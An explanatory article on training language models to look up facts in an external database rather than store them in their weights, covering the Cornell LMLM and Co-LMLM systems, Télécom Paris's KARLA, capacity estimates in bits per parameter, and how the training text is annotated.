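# Storing a language model's facts in an external database instead of its weights

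## What it means to keep facts outside the model

A language model is a program that continues text with words that are likely to follow. Most language models store facts in the same numbers that hold their grammar and style, so nobody can locate a single fact and correct it. Since 2025, groups at Cornell University and Télécom Paris have trained models that fetch facts from a database while they write. The training discourages these models from storing those facts internally.

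*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769". At least three kinds of system can produce that date.

An ordinary language model states that someone was born in August by using its weights, without looking anything up. The date appeared many times in its training text, and once the sentence reaches "born on", the weights make "August" the most likely next word.

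In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents before the model writes anything, and places a few passages in front of the question. In the version that Zhao and colleagues ran for comparison, these were four 100-word passages from Wikipedia. If the search found a good passage, the model takes the date from it. But it is still an ordinary model, with its own memorised date in its weights.

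A model with an external database looks up facts as it writes. After "Napoleon was born on", for example, it writes a marker and a short query, "Napoleon, Birth Date", before giving the date. The surrounding software pauses the model, finds the matching entry, and inserts "August 15, 1769" after the query. The model then copies the date into its sentence. Software can remove the lookup afterwards, leaving ordinary prose.

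The ordinary model, the RAG model and the database model all print the same words, but they differ when somebody wants to change or delete a date. The ordinary model has no place to do that. With RAG, one can edit the Wikipedia passage, but the old date stays in the model and may resurface. With the database, editing the row is enough, provided that training kept the date out of the model, which only experiments can show.

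### Tokens, loss and weights

Models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Their basic operation is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. A model computes these probabilities with its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch has 382 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The facts that a model can state from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge.

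Training compares each prediction with the token that follows in the training text. The training loss penalizes poor predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, summed over the text.

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose a model predicting Napoleon's birthday has learned only that a day of the month follows "born on August", and gives each of the 31 days the same probability. Its loss on the correct token, "15", is about 3.4. A model that gives "15" a probability of 95 percent has a loss of about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it leads the model to store the birthday in its weights, even though nobody put it there deliberately. When the answer already appears a few tokens earlier in the text, the model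 can copy it instead, and offloading relies on this.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, $\exp(\mathcal{L}/N)$, and lower values are better. A model that gave each token in the text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

A fact triple expresses a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings let software match a query for Napoleon's "Birthday" to a database entry filed under "Birth Date".

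### Three conditions for offloading

A fact is offloaded, or externalised, if the model is not trained to predict it, the model itself generates a request for it at the point where the text needs it, and the answer comes from a store that people can read and edit.

The prediction condition matters most. In a training text with lookups, the value tokens (the text the database returns) are excluded from the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce them. In the Napoleon example, the date appears again in the sentence itself, where it does count toward the loss, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup result.

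The other two conditions, explicit requests and a readable store, determine what an operator can do with the finished model. Software can detect when an explicit request finds nothing, but a model that answers from its weights gives no such signal. A readable store lets a person trace a date in the output to one entry, then correct or delete that entry without changing the weights.

Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from three systems. Zhao and colleagues at Cornell trained the relational LMLM ("limited memory language model") from scratch on Wikipedia text with lookups written into it. It writes each query in words, as an entity and a relation. Co-LMLM, also from Cornell (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, *Co-LMLM*, 2026), instead searches with a vector, a list of numbers taken directly from the model's internal state. KARLA, from Télécom Paris (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger,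 *KARLA*, 2026), takes a finished model and trains it further (fine-tuning) to query an existing database.

KARLA meets the prediction condition only in part. Its fine-tuning skips the value tokens, but the Qwen3 models it starts from had already memorised many facts in their original training. In a tenth of the fine-tuning lookups, the database returns a failure marker, which teaches the model to fall back on its weights when a real lookup fails. This is a sensible choice if the goal is to get correct answers from a database, but a defect if the goal is to remove the facts from the model.

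### What RAG and tool use leave undone

RAG easily meets the requirement for a readable store, since its documents are plain text. It usually fails the condition about requests, because software fetches passages whether or not the model needs them. RAG doesn't have to work this way, and Feldman and colleagues point to variants such as Self-RAG and DRAGIN in which the model decides when to retrieve. The lasting gap is in training. Most RAG systems give documents to a model that learned to predict every token of its training text, including the facts. Even systems that use retrieval during training leave most of that knowledge in the weights, so the documents add to it rather than replace it.

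Retrieved evidence can conflict with what the model has memorised. Crespin and colleagues list the possible failures: the model may ignore the retrieved evidence, blend it with memorised material, or make claims the source does not support.

Ordinary tool use comes closer to keeping facts outside the model. Toolformer, a 2023 method, trains a model to write calls to outside services within its text, so the request comes from the model itself. The relational LMLM borrows this approach. But Toolformer adds the skill after the main training, when the facts are already in the weights. It is meant to extend what the model can do, and a model with a search tool may still have the answer memorised.

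Whether a model with database access looks a fact up or recalls it from its weights is then a matter of habit. Crespin and colleagues gave a model the full list of relations in a database and instructions for querying it. The model sometimes managed to use the database for single questions, but when it had to write a whole biography, it typically issued one query and then wrote the rest from memory. This shows that a model can have access to a database without relying on it. The result is weak evidence about the best that tool use can achieve, because the model was only prompted and had no training in tool use for the task.

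### Common and specific knowledge

Proposals for external storage move only part of what a model has learned into a database. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025), the first version of the relational LMLM paper, distinguishes specific knowledge, which goes in the database, from common knowledge, which stays in the model. Its example is a longer form of the Napoleon sentence, which adds that he was born in Ajaccio, Corsica, to Letizia Bonaparte. The date, the town and the names are specific knowledge, while it is common knowledge that Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time.

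Whether knowledge belongs in the weights depends on how widely it applies, not on how often it appears in text. The knowledge that people have birthdays applies to every person the model will write about, so it belongs in the weights. Napoleon's birthday appears in many texts, but it doesn't help the model with anyone else's, so storing it in the weights takes up capacity that serves only that one fact.

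Common knowledge is also worth keeping in the weights because the model needs it to write queries. To write the query "Napoleon, Birth Date", it has to have learned that Napoleon is a person and that people have birth dates. Crespin and colleagues point out that population is an obvious thing to look up about Paris, but that a reasonable query for "9-hydroxyrisperidone" is harder to choose. A model that cannot recognize this as a drug cannot determine which relations apply. KARLA therefore gives the model a short description of each entity along with its name.

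The line between facts that go in the database and knowledge that stays in the weights is less clear than the Napoleon example suggests, and each system draws it differently. For the relational LMLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked up the first sample of training text, with instructions to extract all atomic facts, down to the word "American" in a sentence about Beyoncé. The instructions for Co-LMLM were to extract only facts that someone would type a search query to find. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg qualifies, but "Paris is the capital of France" is excluded on the grounds that nobody needs to look it up. By the 2025 criterion, the Paris fact is as specific as any, since it transfers to no other city, so Co-LMLM deliberately leaves some specific facts in the weights because they are so well known. KARLA can look up only the kinds of facts its existing database covers. The version built on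 YAGO, a general encyclopedic database, can query only 99 relations.

Zhao and colleagues trained two models of the same size for one pass through the same text, one with lookups and one without, and compared their losses on the tokens that state each fact. For the name of the astronomer Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor, Donald Menzel, the loss was 3.23 higher without lookups, which means that the model gave the right tokens a probability about 25 times lower. For the statement that Kagoshima District lies in Kagoshima Prefecture, the gap was only 0.003, because the district's name already gives the answer and a lookup is unnecessary. The gap identifies the facts for which a database helps most, though it does not exactly match the distinction between common and specific facts, since it is small for both a famous date and a guessable one.

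A lot of specific knowledge, such as the plot of a novel or the steps of a proof, also fits poorly into a triple. The relational LMLM and KARLA handle only facts about entities that can be written as triples. Co-LMLM stores free-form text, so it can hold more kinds of knowledge, though its entries are also mostly short.

### Five tests of factual accuracy

The tests that researchers use on these systems all reward short, checkable facts, so they measure offloading where it should do best.

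*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FactScore metric, which breaks biographies written by a model into atomic facts and gives the percentage that Wikipedia supports. It measures precision and ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used the first 100 people on the list and had ChatGPT check the facts, while Feldman and colleagues used 183 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

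In T-REx, the model has to complete a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the missing word is "actor". Both Cornell papers use 11,615 such statements and count an answer as correct if it appears within the model's first five words.

PopQA is a set of questions about long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text. The portion used here has 1,399 questions about entities whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. One question is what Ufa is the capital of. TriviaQA covers general knowledge more broadly, and the set that Feldman and colleagues used has 17,944 questions. In both, the model's output counts as correct if it contains an accepted form of the answer.

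SimpleQA Verified consists of 1,000 difficult questions with short, definite answers, such as the university where David Hibbett took his bachelor's degree. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, selected them from a larger OpenAI set to measure what models can recall from their weights, without search or any other tool. A model that consults a database therefore uses help that the test was designed to exclude. When several questions shared a source, the Google team preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and it later discarded questions that all the leading models got right. This selection favors facts that models recall poorly, which are the ones a database can help with most. The scoring can differ too. Haas and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted,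 whereas Feldman and colleagues report only the share of all questions.

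## Why looking a fact up can cost less than memorising it

A model's weights can hold only so many facts, and several groups have measured how many. A model also needs some weights to query a database, but it need not use more as the database grows. The saving in weights is clearest for small models and for facts that rarely appear in training text.

### Counting the bits in a model's weights

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so the information in a fact depends on how many answers were possible. If a person is equally likely to have attended any of 300 universities, specifying the right one takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits.

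Real text is hard to measure this way because nobody knows how predictable its facts are. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore used biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, and wrote these up in English sentences. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, each biography holds about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. None of the six facts helps to predict another, so a model can get them right only by storing them. The biographies also give the city where each person works, which adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

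Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies and measured the loss on the tokens that state the facts. A lower loss means that the model has stored more. For one person, the amount is

$$\text{bits stored} = \log_2 S - \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible biographies and $\ell$ is the total loss on that person's facts. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss into bits. Suppose a model has narrowed a person's university down to three equally likely candidates. It still lacks log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, so it has stored 6.6 of the 8.2. The full count also includes some bits for the names, since the model has to learn which names occur.

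When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Rounding the finished weights from 16 bits to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Repetition mattered much more, with capacity falling to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. It fell another twentyfold when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. Even with 1,000 appearances per fact, capacity amid junk was 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances in clean text. Marking the start of each useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

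At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they estimate total 20.5 billion words. Their comparison assumes that each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average, which they did not measure. If they are right, a mid-sized model has room for the facts in an encyclopedia, and the obstacle to storing them is that most appear far fewer than 1,000 times in training.

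### Newer estimates of capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens instead of biographies. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits and contained no pattern to learn. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

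This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, perhaps partly because a model trained on random strings doesn't have to learn English or attach facts to names. Fine-tuning gives a similar range. *KARLA* trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that such an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter.

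Commercial and open models show the same dependence on size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and used them to test 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although newer models' reasoning had improved quickly. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Larger models usually also train on more text, so size may not be the only cause.

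*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews a 2024 estimate that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters, though longer training might lower this. In its own experiments, the width a model needed for perfect memorisation grew only logarithmically with dataset size. This pattern cannot continue indefinitely for arbitrary facts, because a model with a fixed number of weights can give only a limited number of different sets of answers.

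### The theorem of Houliston and colleagues

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) use this counting argument to compare memorising facts with looking them up. They treat a set of facts as a table with a row for each name, a column for each attribute and a value in each cell. A type of model can memorise such tables if, for every possible table, some setting of its weights lets it answer every question about that table correctly.

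A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings, and each setting produces one set of answers. Every possible table therefore needs a setting of its own. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of names, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attributes and $\mathcal{V}_a$ the set of values that attribute $a$ can take, counting the tables gives

$$P \geq \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \log_2 |\mathcal{V}_a|$$

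In the synthetic data that Houliston and colleagues used, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Storing these four facts takes 31.2 bits per person, an average of 7.8 per fact. Storing the facts for twice as many people takes at least twice as many parameters, whatever the training method. A parameter can physically hold 16 bits, but real models store far less, so Houliston and colleagues suggest using the measured figure of about 2 bits per parameter for $b$.

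The bound applies to a model that must be able to memorise any table. It sets no limit for a single table known in advance, because a designer could build that table into the model's architecture, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out.

A model that looks facts up escapes the bound because the values never enter its weights. Asked "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it does the following:

1. It identifies the attribute from the fixed words around the name, "Where was" and "born?".
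2. It writes the opening of the query for that attribute, "FIND birthplace FOR".
3. It copies the name from the question, token by token, and closes the query.
4. When the database returns "Germany", it copies that word into its answer.

The model has to store the wording that goes with each attribute but nothing about Thierry de Sienne, since copying works the same way for names that weren't in its training data. Houliston and colleagues show how to build a transformer, the standard kind of language model, that does this with at most eight layers. Its parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names or values. The same weights work with every table, whereas a memorising model needs new weights for each one.

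The proof assumes that each attribute has its own fixed question wording, that the opening words for one attribute never appear inside those for another, and that no token spans the boundary between the name and the words around it. It also assumes that questions and answers stay below a maximum length and that the database always answers a well-formed query correctly. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

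KARLA fits these assumptions best, because it has a closed list of relations. Each relation adds a single token to the model's vocabulary, so Crespin and colleagues argue that the model needs to grow with the number of relations rather than the number of facts. The relational LMLM generates relations as free text, so it has no fixed list of attributes and the theorem does not directly cover it.

### Testing the theorem on small and large models

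To see whether training finds such weights, Houliston and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, on their synthetic people. For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest model that answered at least 95 percent of questions correctly. The memorising models roughly followed a straight line:

$$P \approx 8.14 \times \text{facts} + 5{,}171$$

By this formula, 10,000 facts need about 87,000 parameters. Each fact contains 7.8 bits, so the formula's slope means that each added parameter stores just under 1 bit, about half of Allen-Zhu and Li's best rate.

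The lookup models also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts. Houliston and colleagues then connected the models to databases of facts they had not seen in training. Models trained on fewer than 1,000 facts did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question, because they had memorised their training examples even though a database was available. Models trained on more facts had learned to write queries, so they also worked with the new databases. A model may therefore need a large variety of facts in training before it learns to look them up.

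Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 to 50,000 synthetic facts. They checked for side effects with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Memorising the facts lowered HellaSwag scores, most of all in the smaller models, and even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to use the database left the scores almost unchanged. In the runs with 500 facts, every lookup model kept at least 98 percent of its original score. The models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, while memorising more facts took more steps.

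The researchers attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but their numbers make this doubtful. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts come to about 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the 135-million-parameter model can hold 270 million bits, so the new facts would use about 0.14 percent of its capacity. It is more likely that fine-tuning disturbed weights the model was already using for other things.

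Lookup skills are vulnerable to such disturbance too. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) found that models trained to use tools learned new tasks more accurately than ordinary models, but forgot more of the old ones unless training kept replaying earlier examples. Houliston and colleagues also found that training for tool use was slightly unstable, and stopped it early to preserve other abilities.

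### How large a model would the Cornell database need?

Zhao and colleagues extracted 54.6 million triples from the training text of the relational LMLM, and the largest model that used them had 382 million parameters. Suppose that each triple holds 30 bits. This is an assumption for the sake of the example, since nobody has measured the figure. Memorising every triple at 2 bits per parameter would then take

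$$\frac{54.6 \text{ million} \times 30}{2} \approx 819 \text{ million parameters}$$

This is more than twice the size of the model, before it has any room for grammar.

The result depends heavily on how many bits each fact is assumed to hold. Thirty bits can pick out one value from a billion equally likely ones, which is more than many facts need. Li puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, and the synthetic facts above average about 8. Names of people and titles of works can hold much more because there are so many possibilities. The table shows how many parameters the database would need for different numbers of bits per fact.

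| Assumed bits per triple | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 218 million | 437 million |
| 14 | 382 million | 764 million |
| 30 | 819 million | 1,638 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, the break-even point is 14 bits per triple. Below that average, the facts would in principle fit into the 382-million-parameter model, though above 7 bits they would take up most of it. But storing 2 bits per parameter requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training, and many facts in Wikipedia appear only a few times. Even with 100 appearances each, the model would store fewer bits per parameter, and triples of 8 bits would not fit.

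An 8-billion-parameter model could hold the whole database in about a tenth of its capacity, even at 30 bits per triple. Since a model of that size has room for the facts, the reasons to use a database have to be that facts appear rarely in training and that a database makes them editable.

### Costs that the parameter count leaves out

Many real facts also follow from others, so they take up less room in the weights than independent facts. Houliston and colleagues tested this by making some values depend on a person's family name, so that relatives tended to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The stronger the dependence, the fewer parameters the memorising models needed. A database stores a separate entry for each relative, so it doesn't benefit from such patterns unless somebody designs it to.

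In the extreme case, a short rule can replace a whole table of facts. *T1* (2025) proves that a model with a tool for checking whether a + b = c does not have to memorise a table of sums. But a model can also learn to add, which takes far less room than the table, so comparing the tool only with memorising overstates its benefit.

The model also has to determine which fact to look up. This is easy in the theorem, because the question contains the name and its wording identifies the attribute. It is harder in ordinary prose, which may refer to "her supervisor" or to a town that shares its name with five others. KARLA uses a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters to decide which database entry a name refers to. That model is nearly three times the size of the smallest one that Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned, so the main model's parameter count understates how many parameters the whole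 system needs.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found that recalling a fact from weights takes a skill separate from storing it. They trained one copy of a small model on capitals in five different phrasings, and a second copy on the same capitals only in plain statements. They then trained both copies on a new set of invented capitals, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete that sentence for nearly every new capital. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first copy answered 97.7 percent correctly and the second 0.0 percent. Training the second copy four times as long did not help.

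These models had no database, so the experiment is not direct evidence about lookups. But it shows that storing a fact is not enough to make it usable, so a count of bits per parameter can leave out part of what memorising requires. The skill of answering new phrasings also carried over to facts the model learned later, much as the skill of writing queries carried over to new databases in Houliston and colleagues' experiment. The result also makes it harder to test whether a fact has stayed out of the weights, because a model that fails to state a fact in one phrasing may still be able to state it in another.

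Facts in a database still take up space. At 30 bits each, the 54.6 million triples contain about 205 megabytes of information. Storing them as readable text takes more, and the software also needs an index to search them. Weights also take up more than 205 megabytes, since 819 million parameters at 16 bits each occupy about 1.6 gigabytes. Disk space is cheaper than the fast memory in which a model runs, and the software needs a database entry only when a query requires it. However, each lookup adds time that recall from the weights does not.

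## Building the database and marking facts in the training text

A model can learn to look facts up only from text that contains lookups, and Wikipedia has none. Preparing the training text therefore means finding the facts in billions of words, marking them and entering them in a database. Both Cornell teams had a large commercial model do this for a small sample, then trained cheaper models to do the same for the rest. KARLA instead starts with a finished database and generates text to match it.

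### From Wikipedia to 54.6 million triples

The relational LMLM's training text is about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which Zhao and colleagues prepared in three stages.

GPT-4o first annotated a sample. Its instructions were to insert a lookup before each fact without changing the original wording, using full names for entities and standard, reusable names for relations. In "Beyoncé Giselle Knowles-Carter (born September 4, 1981)", the lookup for her birth date goes between "born" and the date. A lookup may come only after the text has mentioned both the entity and the relation, because the finished model must write the query from the words before it. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 1,000 documents, but the appendix lists 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and another 1,000 from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

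GPT-4o sometimes broke the rule about order, probably because it receives the whole passage before annotating it. If a passage begins "She moved to Paris in 1921" and gives the woman's name only in the next sentence, GPT-4o can put her name in the first query, but a model that writes from left to right won't have reached the name yet.

The second stage removes such lookups. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 19,000 SQuAD passages that GPT-4o had annotated. They stopped training this model, which they call the corrector, early, after two passes through the data, so that it would learn the usual pattern of lookups but not GPT-4o's mistakes. Lookups that depart from the pattern therefore get a high loss. The team discarded the 10 percent of lookups whose entity or relation had the highest loss. These included queries that relied on later text, overly specific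 queries and badly formatted ones.

In the third stage, a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the cleaned sample and became the annotator, which marked up the whole corpus. This took about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, 1.5 times as many as training a standard 382-million-parameter model on the same text. The corpus only has to be annotated once, since the annotated text can be used to train any number of models.

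The choice of sample mattered more than the corrector. Zhao and colleagues measured how well different versions of the annotator predicted the lookups in a cleaned test set. The loss on Wikipedia lookups was 5 percent higher without the corrector's filtering and 50 percent higher when the annotator trained on SQuAD passages alone. These losses measure how closely the annotator imitates GPT-4o, not whether its triples are true.

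The finished database has 54.6 million triples, with 9.5 million entities, 8.5 million relations and 16.2 million distinct values. The instructions were to use reusable relation names, but the average name occurs in only about six triples. Many of these names must be different wordings of the same relation, which is one reason the software matches queries by meaning rather than exact spelling.

Some triples also make little sense outside the sentence they came from. An article on Havering Country Park in London describes how ownership passed to Havering Council in 1986. The annotator stored the year under the entity "Havering Council" and the relation "Ownership Year". That database row shows that the council came to own something in 1986, but not what.

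The pipeline also missed facts because it cut each document off after 1,024 tokens. Feldman and colleagues found that this discarded about half of the available text. To compare the relational LMLM with their own system, they rebuilt it using full documents, a larger sample of 12,750 annotated examples and a smaller, 4-billion-parameter annotator. The rebuilt database has about 145 million triples, so the original covered far less of Wikipedia than it could have.

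### Marking spans instead of writing triples

Co-LMLM replaces the triple with a span, a stretch of the original text that states a fact. Its annotators mark each span, and the database stores it word for word. The annotators also write a question that the span answers, and training uses these questions to teach the model what to search for. For the span "21 May 1925" in an article on the Polish painter Stefan Gierowski, the question is when he was born.

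The sample was much larger than the one used for the relational LMLM. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, annotated 15,000 Wikipedia articles and 45,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Its annotations got noticeably worse as documents got longer, so Feldman and colleagues fed it 512 tokens at a time in a running conversation.

The instructions for Gemini run to several pages, mostly about what to mark and how to phrase the question. A marked span should be as short as possible while still making sense alone. For example, "Paris" is enough to answer where a ceremony took place, but the answer to how many medals a team won has to be "25 medals in total" because "25" is unclear alone.

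Gemini also had to skip several kinds of statement besides common knowledge:

- dictionary definitions, such as what a multi-tool is
- actions that follow from a role, such as a firefighter putting out a fire
- details that mean something only within one document, such as "formula 11"

The name of a song Led Zeppelin performed is worth marking, but the fact that they performed songs is not. The instructions suggest marking facts about as densely as a good encyclopedia article uses hyperlinks.

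A question must make sense to someone who has never seen the document, and it must not use information that comes later in the text. For example, one text describes an article by a journalist at the *Sydney Evening News* about work at Narrabri in July 1913. If the span is the newspaper's name, the question must not mention July 1913, because the date comes after the name. The model trains on these questions, so a date in a question could end up in its weights.

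Gemini also wrote a paraphrase of each answer, such as "May 21, 1925" for "21 May 1925". In training, the paraphrase replaces the text that the database would return, so the model learns to fit a retrieved fact into a sentence with different wording.

### Why Co-LMLM uses two annotators

Feldman and colleagues trained two small models on Gemini's sample and ran them over the full text. The first is a tagger based on ModernBERT, a model that reads text but does not generate it. The tagger labels each token as the beginning of a fact, the inside of a fact or neither. The second model, with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a question and a paraphrased answer for each marked span.

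The tagger only marks positions in the existing text, so each span matches its source exactly. Errors in the database can come from Wikipedia or from badly placed boundaries, but not from a model generating a wrong date. A single model could have done both jobs by rewriting each document with the annotations included, as the relational LMLM's annotator does, but it would have to generate every word again and may change some of them.

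The division also saves computing time. The question generator processes a document once and reuses the stored result for each question. Documents added to the database later don't need questions. The tagger marks their spans, and one pass through Co-LMLM produces the vector that indexes each span.

This pipeline produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with 145 million triples for the rebuilt relational LMLM. Adding 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu brought the total to about 2.2 billion entries. Some entries repeat the same fact, because every marked mention gets its own entry. If ten articles give Napoleon's birth date, the database can hold it ten times, and correcting it then means finding all ten entries.

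Free-form spans also make individual entries harder to read. A triple includes its subject, but a span may be just "1866", and a reader needs the source document to tell what happened that year. Each entry in Co-LMLM's database links to its source.

### How accurate the annotations are

To check the two annotators, Feldman and colleagues ran them on roughly the first 512 tokens of 25 Wikipedia articles outside the training sample. The annotators produced 790 annotations. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, judged each one against the guidelines and searched the articles for facts the tagger had missed. The researchers checked several articles by hand.

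The audit found 723 facts that should have been annotated. It measured precision and recall at two levels of strictness. Precision is the share of annotations that are correct, and recall is the share of the 723 facts that the annotators captured.

| Standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Span, question and answer all correct | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Real fact found, even if the span is imperfect | 89.1% | 97.4% |

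The tagger missed only 19 facts, partly because it makes so many annotations. Gemini made 620 on the same text, about a fifth fewer than the tagger. The tagger caused 61 percent of the 189 faulty annotations, and the question generator caused the rest. The table gives examples of four common errors.

| Error | Share of faulty annotations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text is not a real fact | 31.7% | Part of a clause about two Army commands "both headquartered at the Presidio of San Francisco" |
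| Question and span do not match | 14.3% | The question is when the Seneca Schoolhouse was built, but the marked span does not answer it |
| Span too short | 10.1% | For Schalk Burger, a "South African former professional rugby union player", the question is which region he represents |
| Question gives away a fact | 8.5% | "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?", although the text mentions his readership only later |

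Most of the remaining errors were vague questions, spans that were too long, and facts the tagger had already marked earlier in the article.

These errors do different kinds of harm. A span that isn't a fact trains the model to make pointless lookups, and a mismatched question trains it to search for the wrong thing. A question that gives away a later fact puts that fact into the training text, where the model can learn it. A missed fact stays in the text as ordinary words, so the model learns to predict it like any other text. Feldman and colleagues did not measure how much harm each type of error does, but they argue that the trained models' results show the annotations are good enough.

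The audit is small, and it relies on one AI model, Claude, both to judge the annotations and to find missing facts. A fact that Claude and the tagger both overlooked would not count against recall. The audit also covered only the openings of Wikipedia articles, which are unusually dense and orderly. About nine-tenths of the entries in the larger database come from web pages, where the annotators may do worse. The losses Zhao and colleagues report for their own annotator can't be converted into precision or recall, so the two pipelines have no common measure of quality.

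*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) avoids marking individual facts by replacing the names of people, places and events in the training text with placeholders, so the model has no names to attach facts to.

### KARLA's route from database to text

Crespin and colleagues tried KARLA with two databases. YAGO has 109 million facts about 49 million entities, drawn mainly from Wikidata. PrimeKG combines 20 biomedical sources and has about 4 million facts on subjects such as diseases, drugs and genes. YAGO had 99 relations after the team removed technical ones such as web addresses, and PrimeKG has 18.

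Crespin and colleagues had a model write new text around facts from the database. To add queries to existing text, they would have had to find each name, decide which database entry it refers to and work out which relation the sentence expresses, and each of these steps is a research problem of its own. Existing text also mentions some relations so rarely that a model would see too few examples to learn them. For the new text, the team chose facts so that every relation appears often enough.

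Choosing facts at random would favour common relations such as birth dates, and would produce unconnected sentences about different entities. The sampling rule instead collects several facts about one entity at a time:

1. Find the relation with the fewest examples so far.
2. Pick a random entity that has this relation in the database.
3. Add up to six of the entity's other relations, leaving out any that already have 2,000 examples.
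4. Use these facts as the material for one paragraph, with one value chosen at random where a relation has several.

The procedure repeats until every relation has at least 1,000 examples. No relation gets more than 2,000, because step 3 leaves out relations that have reached that limit and step 1 picks only relations still below 1,000. The same entity may come up more than once, so even a rare relation reaches the target. If only 50 entities have it, each appears in about 20 paragraphs.

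GPT-5 mini then wrote a paragraph of about 250 tokens for each set of facts and marked where each value appears. Software checked that every marked value matched the database exactly and that no relation was missing. If a paragraph failed, GPT-5 mini received a description of the problem and could try up to two more times. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the sets failed every attempt. The final corpus has 36,929 paragraphs for YAGO and 10,470 for PrimeKG.

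The 99 YAGO relations have at most 2,000 examples each, so the corpus covers fewer than 200,000 facts, or about 0.2 percent of the database. This is enough because the model has to learn how to query each relation, not memorize the facts. With 100 or fewer examples per relation, the fine-tuned models almost never wrote a correct query. Accuracy rose sharply at 500 examples, and by 1,000 it was about the same for all four model sizes. Houliston and colleagues' tiny models likewise needed many different facts before they learned to look facts up.

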